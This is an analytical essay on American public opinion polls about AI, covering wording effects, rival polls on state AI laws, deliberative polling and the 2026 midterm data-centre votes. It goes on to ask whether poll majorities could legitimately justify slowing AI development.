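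ITIF's complaint about priming is weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose treated a "rigged" economy as an established fact and then presented 64% agreement as confirmation. According to Blue Rose's slides, the 64% comes from a separate survey, held three months before the question about workers, in which respondents chose between a rigged economy and a mostly fair one. The phrase about stacking the deck against ordinary people appears in Blue Rose's commentary, not in any question it printed.

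Both sides also reported results selectively. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, in which 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the future development of AI. But ITIF omits another result from the same slide, in which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on "society as a whole". The contrast fits Second Raven's finding that people are more pessimistic when they think about society. Blue Rose reports in its summary that 57% say "the world is moving too fast for them to keep up", but the only question in the deck with that result asked about the pace of AI and didn't mention keeping up.

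### Rival polls on state AI laws

In November 2025, supporters of a national approach to AI wanted Congress to bar states from regulating it, and groups on both sides commissioned polls. They included TechNet, a network of technology executives that wanted a single national policy (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025); Demand Progress, an advocacy group on the left (*National AI Toplines*, 2025); and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had already warned against barring state laws (*Poll*).

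| Sponsor | Choice | For a single national rule or a bar on state laws | For state laws or against the bar | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | One national policy, or 50 states "mandating" their own | 71% | 29% | Not offered |
| Demand Progress | Forbid or allow states to make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress | One national standard only, or a national minimum that states may add to | 34% | 53% | 13% |
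| Institute for Family Studies | Support or oppose blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone can prefer one national policy to fifty separate ones and still object to Congress forbidding a state to add protections. TechNet did not offer the combination of federal and state rules, which seems to be the most popular option. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

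Each sponsor's poll also favored its side through its wording or earlier questions. TechNet first asked respondents whether a single standard was important for keeping America competitive, while Demand Progress first asked whether technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies mentioned a military spending bill, which gave people who dislike attaching unrelated measures to such bills another reason to say no. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, used more loaded wording, asking voters in one Californian district about efforts to "weaken" the state's AI laws. Only 56% were opposed, which is surprisingly low given that wording.

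TechNet's summary changes the meaning of one result. It reports that 68% believe states should not set "security standards" for AI, but respondents had agreed with a much milder statement, that states may lack the necessary knowledge and should not set *national* security standards.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute offered voters a middle option of letting states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Half chose it, 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that condition, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI altogether. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could equally add the first and third and report that 66% would let a national law take over. The disagreement is over what states may do until Congress acts, which matters to anyone worried about concentrated control. Barring states from regulating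 before then would leave companies with fewer regulators, while barring them afterwards would concentrate the power to regulate in Washington.

### Testing the China argument

TechNet's poll gives a rough measure of how far one-sided arguments can move people. TechNet asked respondents to choose between national and state policies, then asked a dozen more questions, nearly all of which contained reasons to prefer a national policy. Several included warnings that China or other adversaries could get ahead. When TechNet repeated the choice, support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%. The gain may have been small because most people who could be persuaded had already been persuaded by questions asked before the first choice.

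America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift, with support for limits on AI falling by 16 points after it raised the threat of Chinese leadership. But like TechNet, it asked the same people twice. People who read an argument and are then asked the same question again can guess that the pollster expects them to change their minds. Others may stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent.

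A split-sample experiment would avoid both problems. Half the respondents would choose between careful and rapid development of AI, and the other half would see the same options with "to stay ahead of countries like China" added to the rapid one. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points under ideal conditions, small enough to detect a shift the size of the one America's New Majority Project found. The Fox News poll that Balara describes used only the version that mentions China, so it can't show how many more people would have chosen careful development without that mention.

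### What a survey answer measures

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why survey answers are so easy to change. Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that on some issues their answers changed almost at random. He concluded that a minority held stable opinions and that many others had "non-attitudes", meaning they had no opinion but picked an answer to be polite.

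John Zaller proposed a different explanation in 1992. He thought most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them contradictory, and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose a woman has six reasons to slow AI and four to speed it up. If she thinks of three at random and sides with the majority of them, she will choose to slow down 67% of the time. Now suppose the pollster mentions one of her four reasons for speed. She learns nothing new and her views stay the same, but that reason is now certain to be among the three. She will then choose to slow down only if both of the others favour it, which happens 42% of the time.

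Christopher Achen had offered a third explanation in 1975: people may have stable opinions that vague questions measure badly.

The table shows the correlation between Annenberg Public Policy Center panel members' answers about AI in early 2026 and their answers roughly four months later.

| Question | Correlation between the two surveys |
|---|---|
| How often they used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
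| AI's expected impact on the country | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| New data centres in their area | 0.55 |

Probably fewer than 45% of respondents were guessing when asked about local data centres. The 45% estimate comes from a simple version of Converse's theory, in which some people give the same answer every time and the rest guess. If both groups produce the same overall mix of answers, the correlation between people's answers in the different surveys equals the share who hold real opinions, which would be 55% here. But opposition to data centres rose by 12 points between the surveys, and guessing alone would not move answers in one direction. Some respondents evidently changed their minds, which also lowers the correlation.

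The figure for AI use supports Achen's argument. People presumably know roughly how often they use a chatbot, yet their answers about it were barely more stable than their predictions about AI's effect on the country. Some people's habits will have changed, but "a few times" and "many times" are also vague enough that one person could describe the same habit differently in February and June.

If Converse is right, pollsters should offer a "not sure" option and analyse the remaining answers. That would not help much if Zaller is right, because the woman with ten reasons is not unsure in the ordinary sense, and no single percentage could capture her opinion. A range of results from different, fair wordings would then be more informative than any one result. Both accounts probably apply to AI. In YouGov's Convention experiment, undecided people took whichever side came with a reason, as Converse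 would expect. Second Raven's respondents had reasons available on both sides and seem to have used different ones, as Zaller would expect.

### Who, or what, is answering

Careful wording helps little if the sample is poor. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 research papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, but they used "representative" inconsistently. In 38 of the papers, researchers designed the survey without feedback from participants, so they had less chance of noticing that people understood a question differently.

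The AI Policy Institute's poll also used an opt-in panel. In its defence, the institute says that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. This is reassuring about the institute's own fieldwork, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the comparison would miss any error that comes from polling volunteers.

The institute also gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. This reduces the influence of people who click without reading, but a fraudster using a language model could probably pass the checks. If a tenth of the respondents to a two-option question were such programs choosing at random, a true split of 78% to 22% would appear as about 75% to 25%. If the programs instead tended to say yes, they would inflate support for whatever statement the pollster presented, much as acquiescence bias does.

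### Which findings survive

The table sorts findings by how rewording affects them. Pairs of numbers give the percentages for and against, or for each side in the order named. Most reversals occur when pollsters change the alternative or the list of options, while adding an argument or a name more often changes the size of a majority. Comparisons between polls are less certain than those within one poll.

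| Effect of rewording | Finding | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direction survives | AI is moving too fast rather than too slowly | 57–2 in Blue Rose's survey, 64–8 in AP-NORC's and 71–2 in one of YouGov's |
| Direction survives | Government oversight of advanced AI | 59–23 to 78–8 across eight questions |
| Direction survives, size changes | A pause on AI research in 2023 | 60–21 in one of YouGov's versions, 51–25 in Rethink Priorities' |
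| Direction survives, size changes | Slowing AI down rather than speeding it up | 47–24 with a middle option in Verasight's poll, 72–8 in an AI Policy Institute poll |
| Direction survives, size changes | Public ownership of half of AI companies' stock | 69% support when "a Senator" proposes it, 64% when Bernie Sanders does |
| Reverses | A temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63–17 against no regulation, 21–66 against safeguards |
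| Reverses | A ban on local data centres | 57–21 against centres without AI rules, 38–47 against centres with safeguards |
| Reverses | A single national AI policy rather than state laws | 71–29 against fifty state policies, 34–53 against a national minimum that states may add to |
| Reverses | Optimism rather than pessimism about AI | 44–41 about its future development, 18–39 about its long-term impact on society |
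| Reverses | Big government rather than Big Tech as the greater threat | 45–32 when Gallup also lists business and labour, 47–52 when Fox News offers only the two |

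## Whether preferences last after people hear arguments, and how much they matter to voters

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast however pollsters word the question, but people can give consistent answers without having thought much about the subject. A government that wanted to act on these answers would also need to know whether people keep their views after hearing arguments, and how much those views matter to them as voters.

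A considered preference is one a person holds after learning the basic facts and hearing opposing arguments. The intensity of a preference is how much a person would do or give up for it, for example by switching parties, paying higher taxes or waiting longer for a medical treatment.

A legitimate slowdown in AI development would need evidence that public support would last after people heard opposing arguments, and that the issue mattered to supporters. The slowdown would last for months or years, and its opponents would spend that time telling the public about its drawbacks. If support then collapsed, officials would be enforcing a policy that the public no longer wanted. If most supporters hardly cared, they might be imposing heavy losses on a minority who cared a great deal. People can hold a lasting view without caring much about it, or care a great deal about a view that might not last.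 Someone might reach a careful view on licensing AI and never think about it again, while a neighbour spends every weekend fighting a data centre without having heard the case for it.

### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland runs a research group that briefs people before asking for their opinions. Its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, went to 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025, and took about 20 minutes. Respondents read about the benefits and dangers of AI. For nearly every proposal, they then:

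1. read what it would require;
2. rated arguments for and against it, from very convincing to very unconvincing;
3. rated the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable);
4. said whether they favoured or opposed it.

Experts from each side of the debate checked that the briefing was balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

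The table shows the share of people who found each argument very or somewhat convincing, then the share who favoured the proposal at the end. "Pre-testing" would require AI used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests by the government or an approved third party before general use.

| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against | In favour | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
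|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-testing | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | none shown | none shown | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government on request | 78–80% | 59–66% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 83–84% | 53–57% | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
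| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% | 75% | 77% | 63% |

Each argument was convincing to a majority, including those against the proposals. The most persuasive argument against any proposal was that pre-testing would give federal bureaucrats "excessive power in shaping AI programs", which 69% found convincing. Fewer people, 60%, were convinced that trying to prevent every harm would slow development and hurt innovation. People seem to have worried more about government power than about lost speed, as they did when Fathom asked about giving up American control.

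Although 69% of respondents found the argument about bureaucrats convincing, 79% favoured pre-testing, so at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) did both. Among Republicans, that share was at least 57%. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, said in a University of Maryland release that the public is wary of regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. The overlap supports that reading, at least for these proposals.

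But the argument also warned that officials would build liberal or conservative values into the tests, so some people may have agreed with it because they worried about bias rather than power. The proposal allowed independent third parties to run the tests, which might reassure people who distrust officials.

Some respondents may have been inclined to agree with whatever argument they were shown. Independents were less convinced than Republicans and Democrats by the arguments both for and against pre-testing, and less supportive of the policy. If they were only more sceptical of regulation, they should have found the arguments against it more convincing than others did. Being less familiar with AI may also explain their answers, since 46% of independents had heard little or nothing about recent developments, compared with 31% of all respondents.

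The arguments for pre-testing had the advantage of being more concrete. One described a real program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and 47% found that argument very convincing. The arguments against were mostly general points about markets and innovation, and at most 25% found any one of them very convincing. The briefing also compared pre-testing to the testing of new drugs before respondents saw any arguments for it.

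Republicans supported pre-testing slightly more than Democrats did, although President Trump's White House had just published a plan recommending against regulating AI. Support rose with education, from 75% among people with a high school education or less to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found that elites were keener than other people on having government write the rules.

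### How firm the support was

The 0-to-10 ratings are a rough measure of enthusiasm. For pre-testing, 70% of respondents gave a 6 or higher, 15% gave a 5, which the scale labelled "just tolerable", and 15% gave a lower rating. Since 79% favoured the policy, at least 9% of all respondents favoured it but rated it no better than tolerable. Among independents, 61% favoured disclosure of training data but only 46% rated it above 5.

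An acceptability rating does not measure what people would give up for a policy. Someone can find pre-testing entirely acceptable but be unwilling to pay an extra dollar a month for it.

The survey also cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because respondents gave their opinions only after reading them. An AI Policy Institute poll allows a rough comparison. It asked whether safety reviews should be required or voluntary, without presenting arguments, and 75% of those who took a side chose required reviews. In the survey, 79% favoured pre-testing after reading ten arguments. The two polls asked about different policies nearly a year apart, but the similar results suggest that hearing objections does not eliminate support for mandatory checks.

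The Program for Public Consultation repeated several questions with a new sample of 2,509 adults in February 2026. Support for pre-testing was almost unchanged at 78%, while support for audits fell from 78% to 74% (*Common Ground 2026*, 2026). National opinion was therefore stable, though individuals could have changed their minds in both directions.

None of the six proposals in the 2025 survey was a policy to slow AI development. Pre-testing would delay the use of some products, but a company could keep training stronger models while it waited for approval. The closest item to a question about pace was an argument for being cautious "even if it means slowing down some innovation", which 84% found convincing. It also included the claim that companies were being reckless and cutting corners on safety, so the 84% figure doesn't show how much delay people would accept.

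The 2026 survey's questions were closer to the issue of who controls AI. It found 80% support for a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulation, and 77% support for an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Lewitus and Thomas, who work for a partner organisation of the programme, report that voters in an earlier survey also favoured an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects.

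The 77% is far above the 47% in Fathom's survey who supported coordinating with other countries on AGI. A treaty to "regulate large-scale AI programs" could mean anything from shared safety standards to a ban on new models, and most people probably pictured something mild. Researchers could learn more by briefing people on a specific treaty, including who could veto American training runs, and then presenting arguments for and against it.

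### Discussing AI face to face with the arguments

Reading arguments alone is a limited kind of deliberation because nobody responds to the reader. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen people with different views discuss a policy in a structured way, and organisers measure their opinions before and after. A control group that answers the questions without deliberating helps researchers separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of outside events, such as a week of bad news about AI.

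Stanford held a deliberation on AI in October 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, covering work, healthcare, housing, consumer rights and companies' legal responsibilities. They did not consider how fast AI should develop or who should set its pace, so even a large change in their views would be weak evidence about public opinion on a slowdown.

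A deliberative poll of this size would also miss modest changes. If researchers compared only the final answers of the 202 participants and the 273 people in the control group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points under ideal conditions, and about 18 for the Colorado groups. Measuring how much each person changed would be more precise, which is one reason to ask people before deliberation as well as after.

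Opinions measured at the end of an event might also fade after participants go home. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* uses a one-year follow-up of a larger experiment to study whether the judgements people reached in deliberation influenced their votes in midterm elections. A deliberative poll on slowing AI would need a similar follow-up, since the policy might have to stay in place through several elections.

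### Does deliberation create the opinions it reports?

A critic could argue that these exercises don't measure what the public thinks. For example, a retired teacher who has never considered whether companies should disclose their training data reads a briefing, rates four arguments and says she favours disclosure. If she had no opinion beforehand, which is common on unfamiliar subjects, her answer comes from what the organisers gave her to read, and with a different briefing she might have opposed disclosure. Her answer also doesn't describe the views of the other 260 million adults, because they will never read the briefing.

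Defenders can accept most of this. People always form their opinions from something, and most voters rely on headlines, campaign advertisements and conversations with friends. A first opinion on AI that the teacher forms from an attack advertisement is no more authentically hers than one she forms after hearing both sides.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard for distinguishing good from bad chatbot influence on people's views. Under this standard, a chatbot's influence should resemble the effect that a deliberative poll on the same topic would have had on the person. This assumes that deliberation changes opinions and that the change is an improvement.

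This reply justifies deliberation as a way to form opinions, but it also means that the result is a forecast of what people would think under better conditions. The forecast is only useful if it does not depend on who wrote the briefing. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read one of three briefings on a two-year slowdown, written by an AI company, a safety group or a neutral university, each with both sides' arguments. If 60% of readers supported the slowdown whichever briefing they read, and still did six months later, the critic would have a weak case. If support ranged from 35% to 75% depending on the briefing, the result would reflect how the organisers wrote their materials.

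### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

Almost nobody chooses AI when asked for the single most important issue, but more than half of voters said that data centres played a major part in how they voted in November 2026. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos results in the table, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports the NBC result. The Cygnal result comes from Brent Buchanan, who heads that Republican polling firm, quoted in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The last row is from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

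| Poll | What voters judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | AI or data centres under 0.5%; the economy 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | AI 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
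| CBS News exit polls, November | Whether data centres were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |

The exit poll let voters call any number of issues a major factor, while the other polls made them pick one. A voter who worries about her electricity bill and blames data centres for it could name the cost of living as her top issue in the other polls and call data centres a major factor in the exit poll. Reason argues that anger about data centres fed a more general anger about prices in this way.

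People can also care about an issue that ranks low. In the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, fewer than 1% named AI, yet it ranked above crime, gun policies and racism. Plenty of Americans care about crime, but they rarely mention it first.

Hashim and colleagues also point out that a small group can matter if its members vote based on a single issue. If 3% of voters put AI first and all of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 6 points. But many of those voters would have supported the same candidate anyway. If only a third of the group switched, the margin would move by 2 points, enough to decide only a close race.

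All these figures cover AI or data centres as a single category, so they don't show how many voters would rank slowing AI development first. That number is presumably even smaller.

### What the November 2026 midterms showed

AI was newly prominent in the campaign. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, according to Hashim and colleagues. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans ran on hard-line opposition to data centres.

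Although AI was a prominent issue, Hashim (2026) concluded after the election, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that it had not seemed to decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures.

Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against the centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas.

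Voting against a data centre takes more effort than answering a pollster, and the town may lose jobs and tax revenue. But voters lose little access to AI, because the developer can build somewhere else. When Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centres support services like GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine. The 41 places were not a random sample of the country, since a vote happens only where somebody has put a measure on the ballot.

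The measures could still slow AI. According to Hashim, the investment bank Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. But slowing AI may not have been the voters' aim. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers from the University of Massachusetts report that they asked people in August to explain their opposition in their own words. Of those who responded, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life.

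The Massachusetts researchers think that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat. They found that 65% of adults, including 52% of Republicans, opposed data centres in their own community. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had records that the magazine rated as favourable to AI. These losses would be evidence that AI affected the results only if Republicans who held similarly competitive seats were less favourable to it, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere and Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were.

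However, Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new message.

CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The preference seems widespread but weak, because few people abandoned their party over it. But where the local Republican candidate also opposed data centres, voters didn't have to choose between their party and this preference.

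Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, came closest to connecting the election with both speed and control. He told Newsweek's panel that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". A slowdown would address the complaint about speed, but whether it would address the one about control would depend on who ran it. Neither the exit polls nor the ballot measures covered that question.

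## What poll majorities can and cannot justify

A government that ordered AI companies to slow down could cite polls in which most people say AI is moving too fast. The companies could reply that nobody voted for the order. Who is right depends on what makes power legitimate, and political theorists use "legitimate" in two senses.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), traced the belief to tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in the legality of the rules. Normative legitimacy is whether an authority actually has that right, judged by a stated moral standard.

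Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy, which can differ from an authority's actual right to rule. A dictator who controls the news may have 90% approval, while a court that acquits a hated defendant after a fair trial may have almost none. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because people are more likely to resist an authority they think has no right to rule.

Having the right to decide is also different from deciding well. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state is just if its social order promotes its citizens' freedom, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, and that it can be one without the other. So someone could prove that slowing AI would save lives without showing that a president or a treaty council has the right to order it.

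RAND's survey report, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, measures trust, which is weaker than consent. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. People can trust one candidate for that role more than any other and still refuse to put it in charge. In John Locke's theory of government by consent, people who consent take on an obligation to obey. RAND's respondents took on no obligation, and their most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues also write that proposals for AI governance have "a strong foundation of public legitimacy". That fairly describes support for oversight in general, but they acknowledge that the public has not settled on an overseer.

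### The argument in four premises

The argument that polls license a slowdown needs four premises:

1. Most people want AI development to slow down.
2. They hold this preference stably, and with enough information for it to count.
3. If most of the people affected want something, an authority has both a reason and a right to do it.
4. The authority that would slow AI is one that those people accept.

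If all four are true, that authority may slow AI.

Surveys support the first premise better than the second. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast however pollsters word the question, but pollsters have not tested whether support for a long slowdown survives opposing arguments. Even if better surveys confirmed both, the argument would still depend on its other two premises.

### What gives a majority its authority

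The third premise combines a reason to act with a right to act, and a reason is much easier to establish. If most people on a street want a neighbour to stop practising the drums at night, the neighbour has a reason to stop. But being in the majority doesn't give the others a right to confiscate the drums, though a town council might gain that right by passing a noise rule.

*On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) gives five criteria for a process that treats all members of a group as political equals, and opinion polls do badly on most of them.

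| Criterion | What it requires | What a typical poll provides |
|---|---|---|
| Effective participation | Equal chances to make one's views known to the others before a decision | Private answers, with no chance to persuade anyone |
| Voting equality | An equal vote for every member | A few thousand respondents, some of whom count for more than others after weighting |
| Enlightened understanding | Equal chances to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences | Often no more than a sentence or two of background |
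| Control of the agenda | Members decide what to vote on and can reopen any decision | Questions that a pollster or sponsor has chosen |
| Inclusion | Full rights for all, or at least most, adult residents | A sample that can include adults who never vote |

Dahl explains the fourth criterion with an imaginary club in which all members have an equal vote, but only on proposals that an executive committee has approved. Only the largest property owners may sit on the committee, so the club will never vote against their interests. A poll's sponsor has similar power over its results. The AI Policy Institute, for instance, got a majority for or against a temporary ban on more powerful AI depending on the alternative it offered.

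Polls don't meet Dahl's criteria for a democratic process, though Dahl admits that no real state fully meets them either. But citizens can vote out a legislature that ignores them, and they can't vote out a pollster. Deliberative polls give participants better information and let them argue with each other, but the organisers still set the agenda and people outside the sample have no vote.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has a different account of why a vote binds the people who lose it. People disagree about justice and the common good, so they need a way to settle disputes that visibly treats them as equals. Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that democracy does this by giving each person an equal say. On this view, a vote's authority comes from the process, not from the majority's preference. Suppose Congress votes to delay new AI models.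 A start-up founder could have campaigned against the bill and can try to get it repealed. If an agency imposed the same delay because of a poll, she would have had no say and probably would not even have been polled.

Christiano also limits what a real majority may do. A democratic assembly loses its authority over a decision that clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, including freedom of expression and privacy. Its authority is also weakened if a sizeable group almost never gets its way. Losing one vote on AI would not make AI developers such a group. The limit protecting rights is more relevant, since the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban some research on algorithms. They compare this to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research and want the ban to be as narrow as possible. A poll can't settle the debatable question of whether publishing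 a better training method is protected speech or more like publishing a weapon design.

Another defence of majorities is that they are often right. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and larger groups do better. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time if each voter has a 55% chance of being right, but wrong about 99.9% of the time if each has a 45% chance. Nobody knows whether members of the public are more likely to be right than wrong about whether slowing AI would make the world safer. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, and people who read the same headlines don't.

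A government could instead try to justify a slowdown without any majority. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by judging for themselves. A regulator that had seen a company's secret test results might meet this standard when judging whether a model is dangerous. But it would have no similar advantage in judging how many months of medical progress to give up for a given reduction in danger. Critics also object that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to command them.

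### Opinion, elections and law

A stricter view is that public opinion binds nobody until elections and legislation turn it into law. Requiring a law has practical advantages. Legislators have to specify, in terms courts can apply, which models to delay, for how long, and what happens to a company that refuses. Voters can also punish legislators for the result.

On this view, polls are still useful to lawmakers. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) call clear signals of public opinion "crucial inputs" to democratic policymaking and warn that policies that ignore them risk losing legitimacy and effectiveness. Tahaei and colleagues cite Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scale, which ranks eight levels of citizen participation. Surveys are on the fourth level, "consultation", which does not by itself give people the power to make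 officials listen. Tahaei and colleagues consider consultation legitimate but not sufficient on its own.

One objection is that elections are a poor way to express opinions about AI. Voters choose between candidates with positions on dozens of subjects, and very few put AI first. If 65% wanted slower AI development but only 3% voted on that basis, both parties could safely ignore the majority for decades. Heavy campaign spending by companies would make this more likely.

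This objection is a good reason to pay attention to polls, but the remedy is a bill or a referendum, not an official's order based on polls. A senator who sees stable majority support for a slowdown has good reason to propose one, and a senator who opposes it owes the public an explanation. Majority support in polls does not give the president or an AI company any new power over anyone else.

### Whose majority counts

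The third premise refers to "the people affected", but most of these polls cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. People in Kenya would also suffer if American companies built something catastrophic, or if an American slowdown delayed a malaria vaccine.

A vote cannot settle who should be allowed to vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in it. In one proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arash Abizadeh argues that foreigners and citizens should both have a say in border policy because borders coerce both. The same reasoning would give foreigners a say over any AI slowdown that a government enforced abroad. It applies less clearly to a company that trains a dangerous model, because the company endangers foreigners without coercing them.

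Christiano thinks majority rule works best in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are bound up with everyone else's. The people of a modern state usually live in one, because they share laws, courts and schools. People in different countries depend on one another less, so he recommends fair negotiation between their governments. The risk of human extinction probably doesn't make the whole planet a common world by his definition, since one shared danger leaves most interests separate. But he treats a common world as only one case in which people have roughly equal stakes, and a decision that might kill everybody looks like another.

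Counting everyone equally could also weaken the case for caution. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, weighting the seven countries by population would shrink the preference for safety over innovation from 12.5 points to about 5.

Lundgren and Tallberg's claim of a "systematic misalignment" between AI policy and what citizens want also depends on which public is considered. They find American policy, which they describe as market-led, national and focused on innovation, the least consistent with public preferences. That criticism is reasonable on safety, but Americans had much weaker preferences about who should write the rules and whether they should be international. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the comparison with real policies in advance, and describing a country's whole policy with three labels takes some judgement. The US government has since held back individual models, which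 makes "market-led" less accurate.

Lundgren and Tallberg also say that China's policy diverges from public preferences because it is national. That is true of the average across all seven countries, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules made by the government and cared little whether those rules aimed at safety or innovation. So Chinese policy seems to match Chinese opinion better than American policy matches American opinion, although Lundgren and Tallberg classify China as a closed autocracy. If matching public preferences were enough for normative legitimacy, China's policy would be more legitimate than America's. Most democratic theorists would reject that conclusion, because Chinese citizens could not remove their government if its policy stopped matching their preferences.

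### An authority that people can challenge

The fourth premise is that people accept the authority that would slow AI. Surveys suggest that few candidates for that role are broadly trusted. Dreksler and colleagues report that in 2023, 63% of Americans and 66% of people in Britain thought government regulators did not understand emerging technologies well enough to regulate them. International bodies face doubts too, since 58% of British adults in another survey were sceptical that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

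People can accept an authority they don't trust. In early 2026, many Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI but had little confidence in it. They may have thought the government had the right to regulate but would do so badly, or only that the alternatives were worse. A question about trust does not distinguish between these views.

Pettit's theory offers a standard that doesn't depend on popularity. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life at will. A tenant is not free in this sense if her landlord could evict her without giving a reason, even if he is kind and never does. To avoid dominating people, a government must give them an equal share of control over its power, including effective ways to contest its decisions.

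An agency that could block AI models would meet this standard only if people could challenge it in practice. It would have to publish its reasons, and an independent court would need the power to overrule it. People outside the industry would need access to that court, so that a patients' group could contest a delay or a town's residents could contest an approval. Otherwise the companies with the most lawyers would have most of the control. This is difficult because an agency can't publish test results that explain how to build a weapon. Judges with security clearance could examine those results in private, but then the public would have to trust the judges.

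The treaty council in the plan by Scher and colleagues would be much harder to challenge. Scher and colleagues propose economic sanctions if a reluctant country needs stronger incentives to join. A Brazilian citizen could vote out the Brazilian government but not the governments of the United States and China, the council's first two members, and a Chinese citizen could not vote out even the Chinese government.

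The council might pass a less demanding test. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane propose that a global institution may rule if it does not contribute to grave injustices, if no obvious alternative would perform better, and if it follows its own procedures. Scher and colleagues rely mostly on the second condition, because they think the race towards superintelligence is more dangerous than their treaty. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous AI is, which opinion polls cannot measure.

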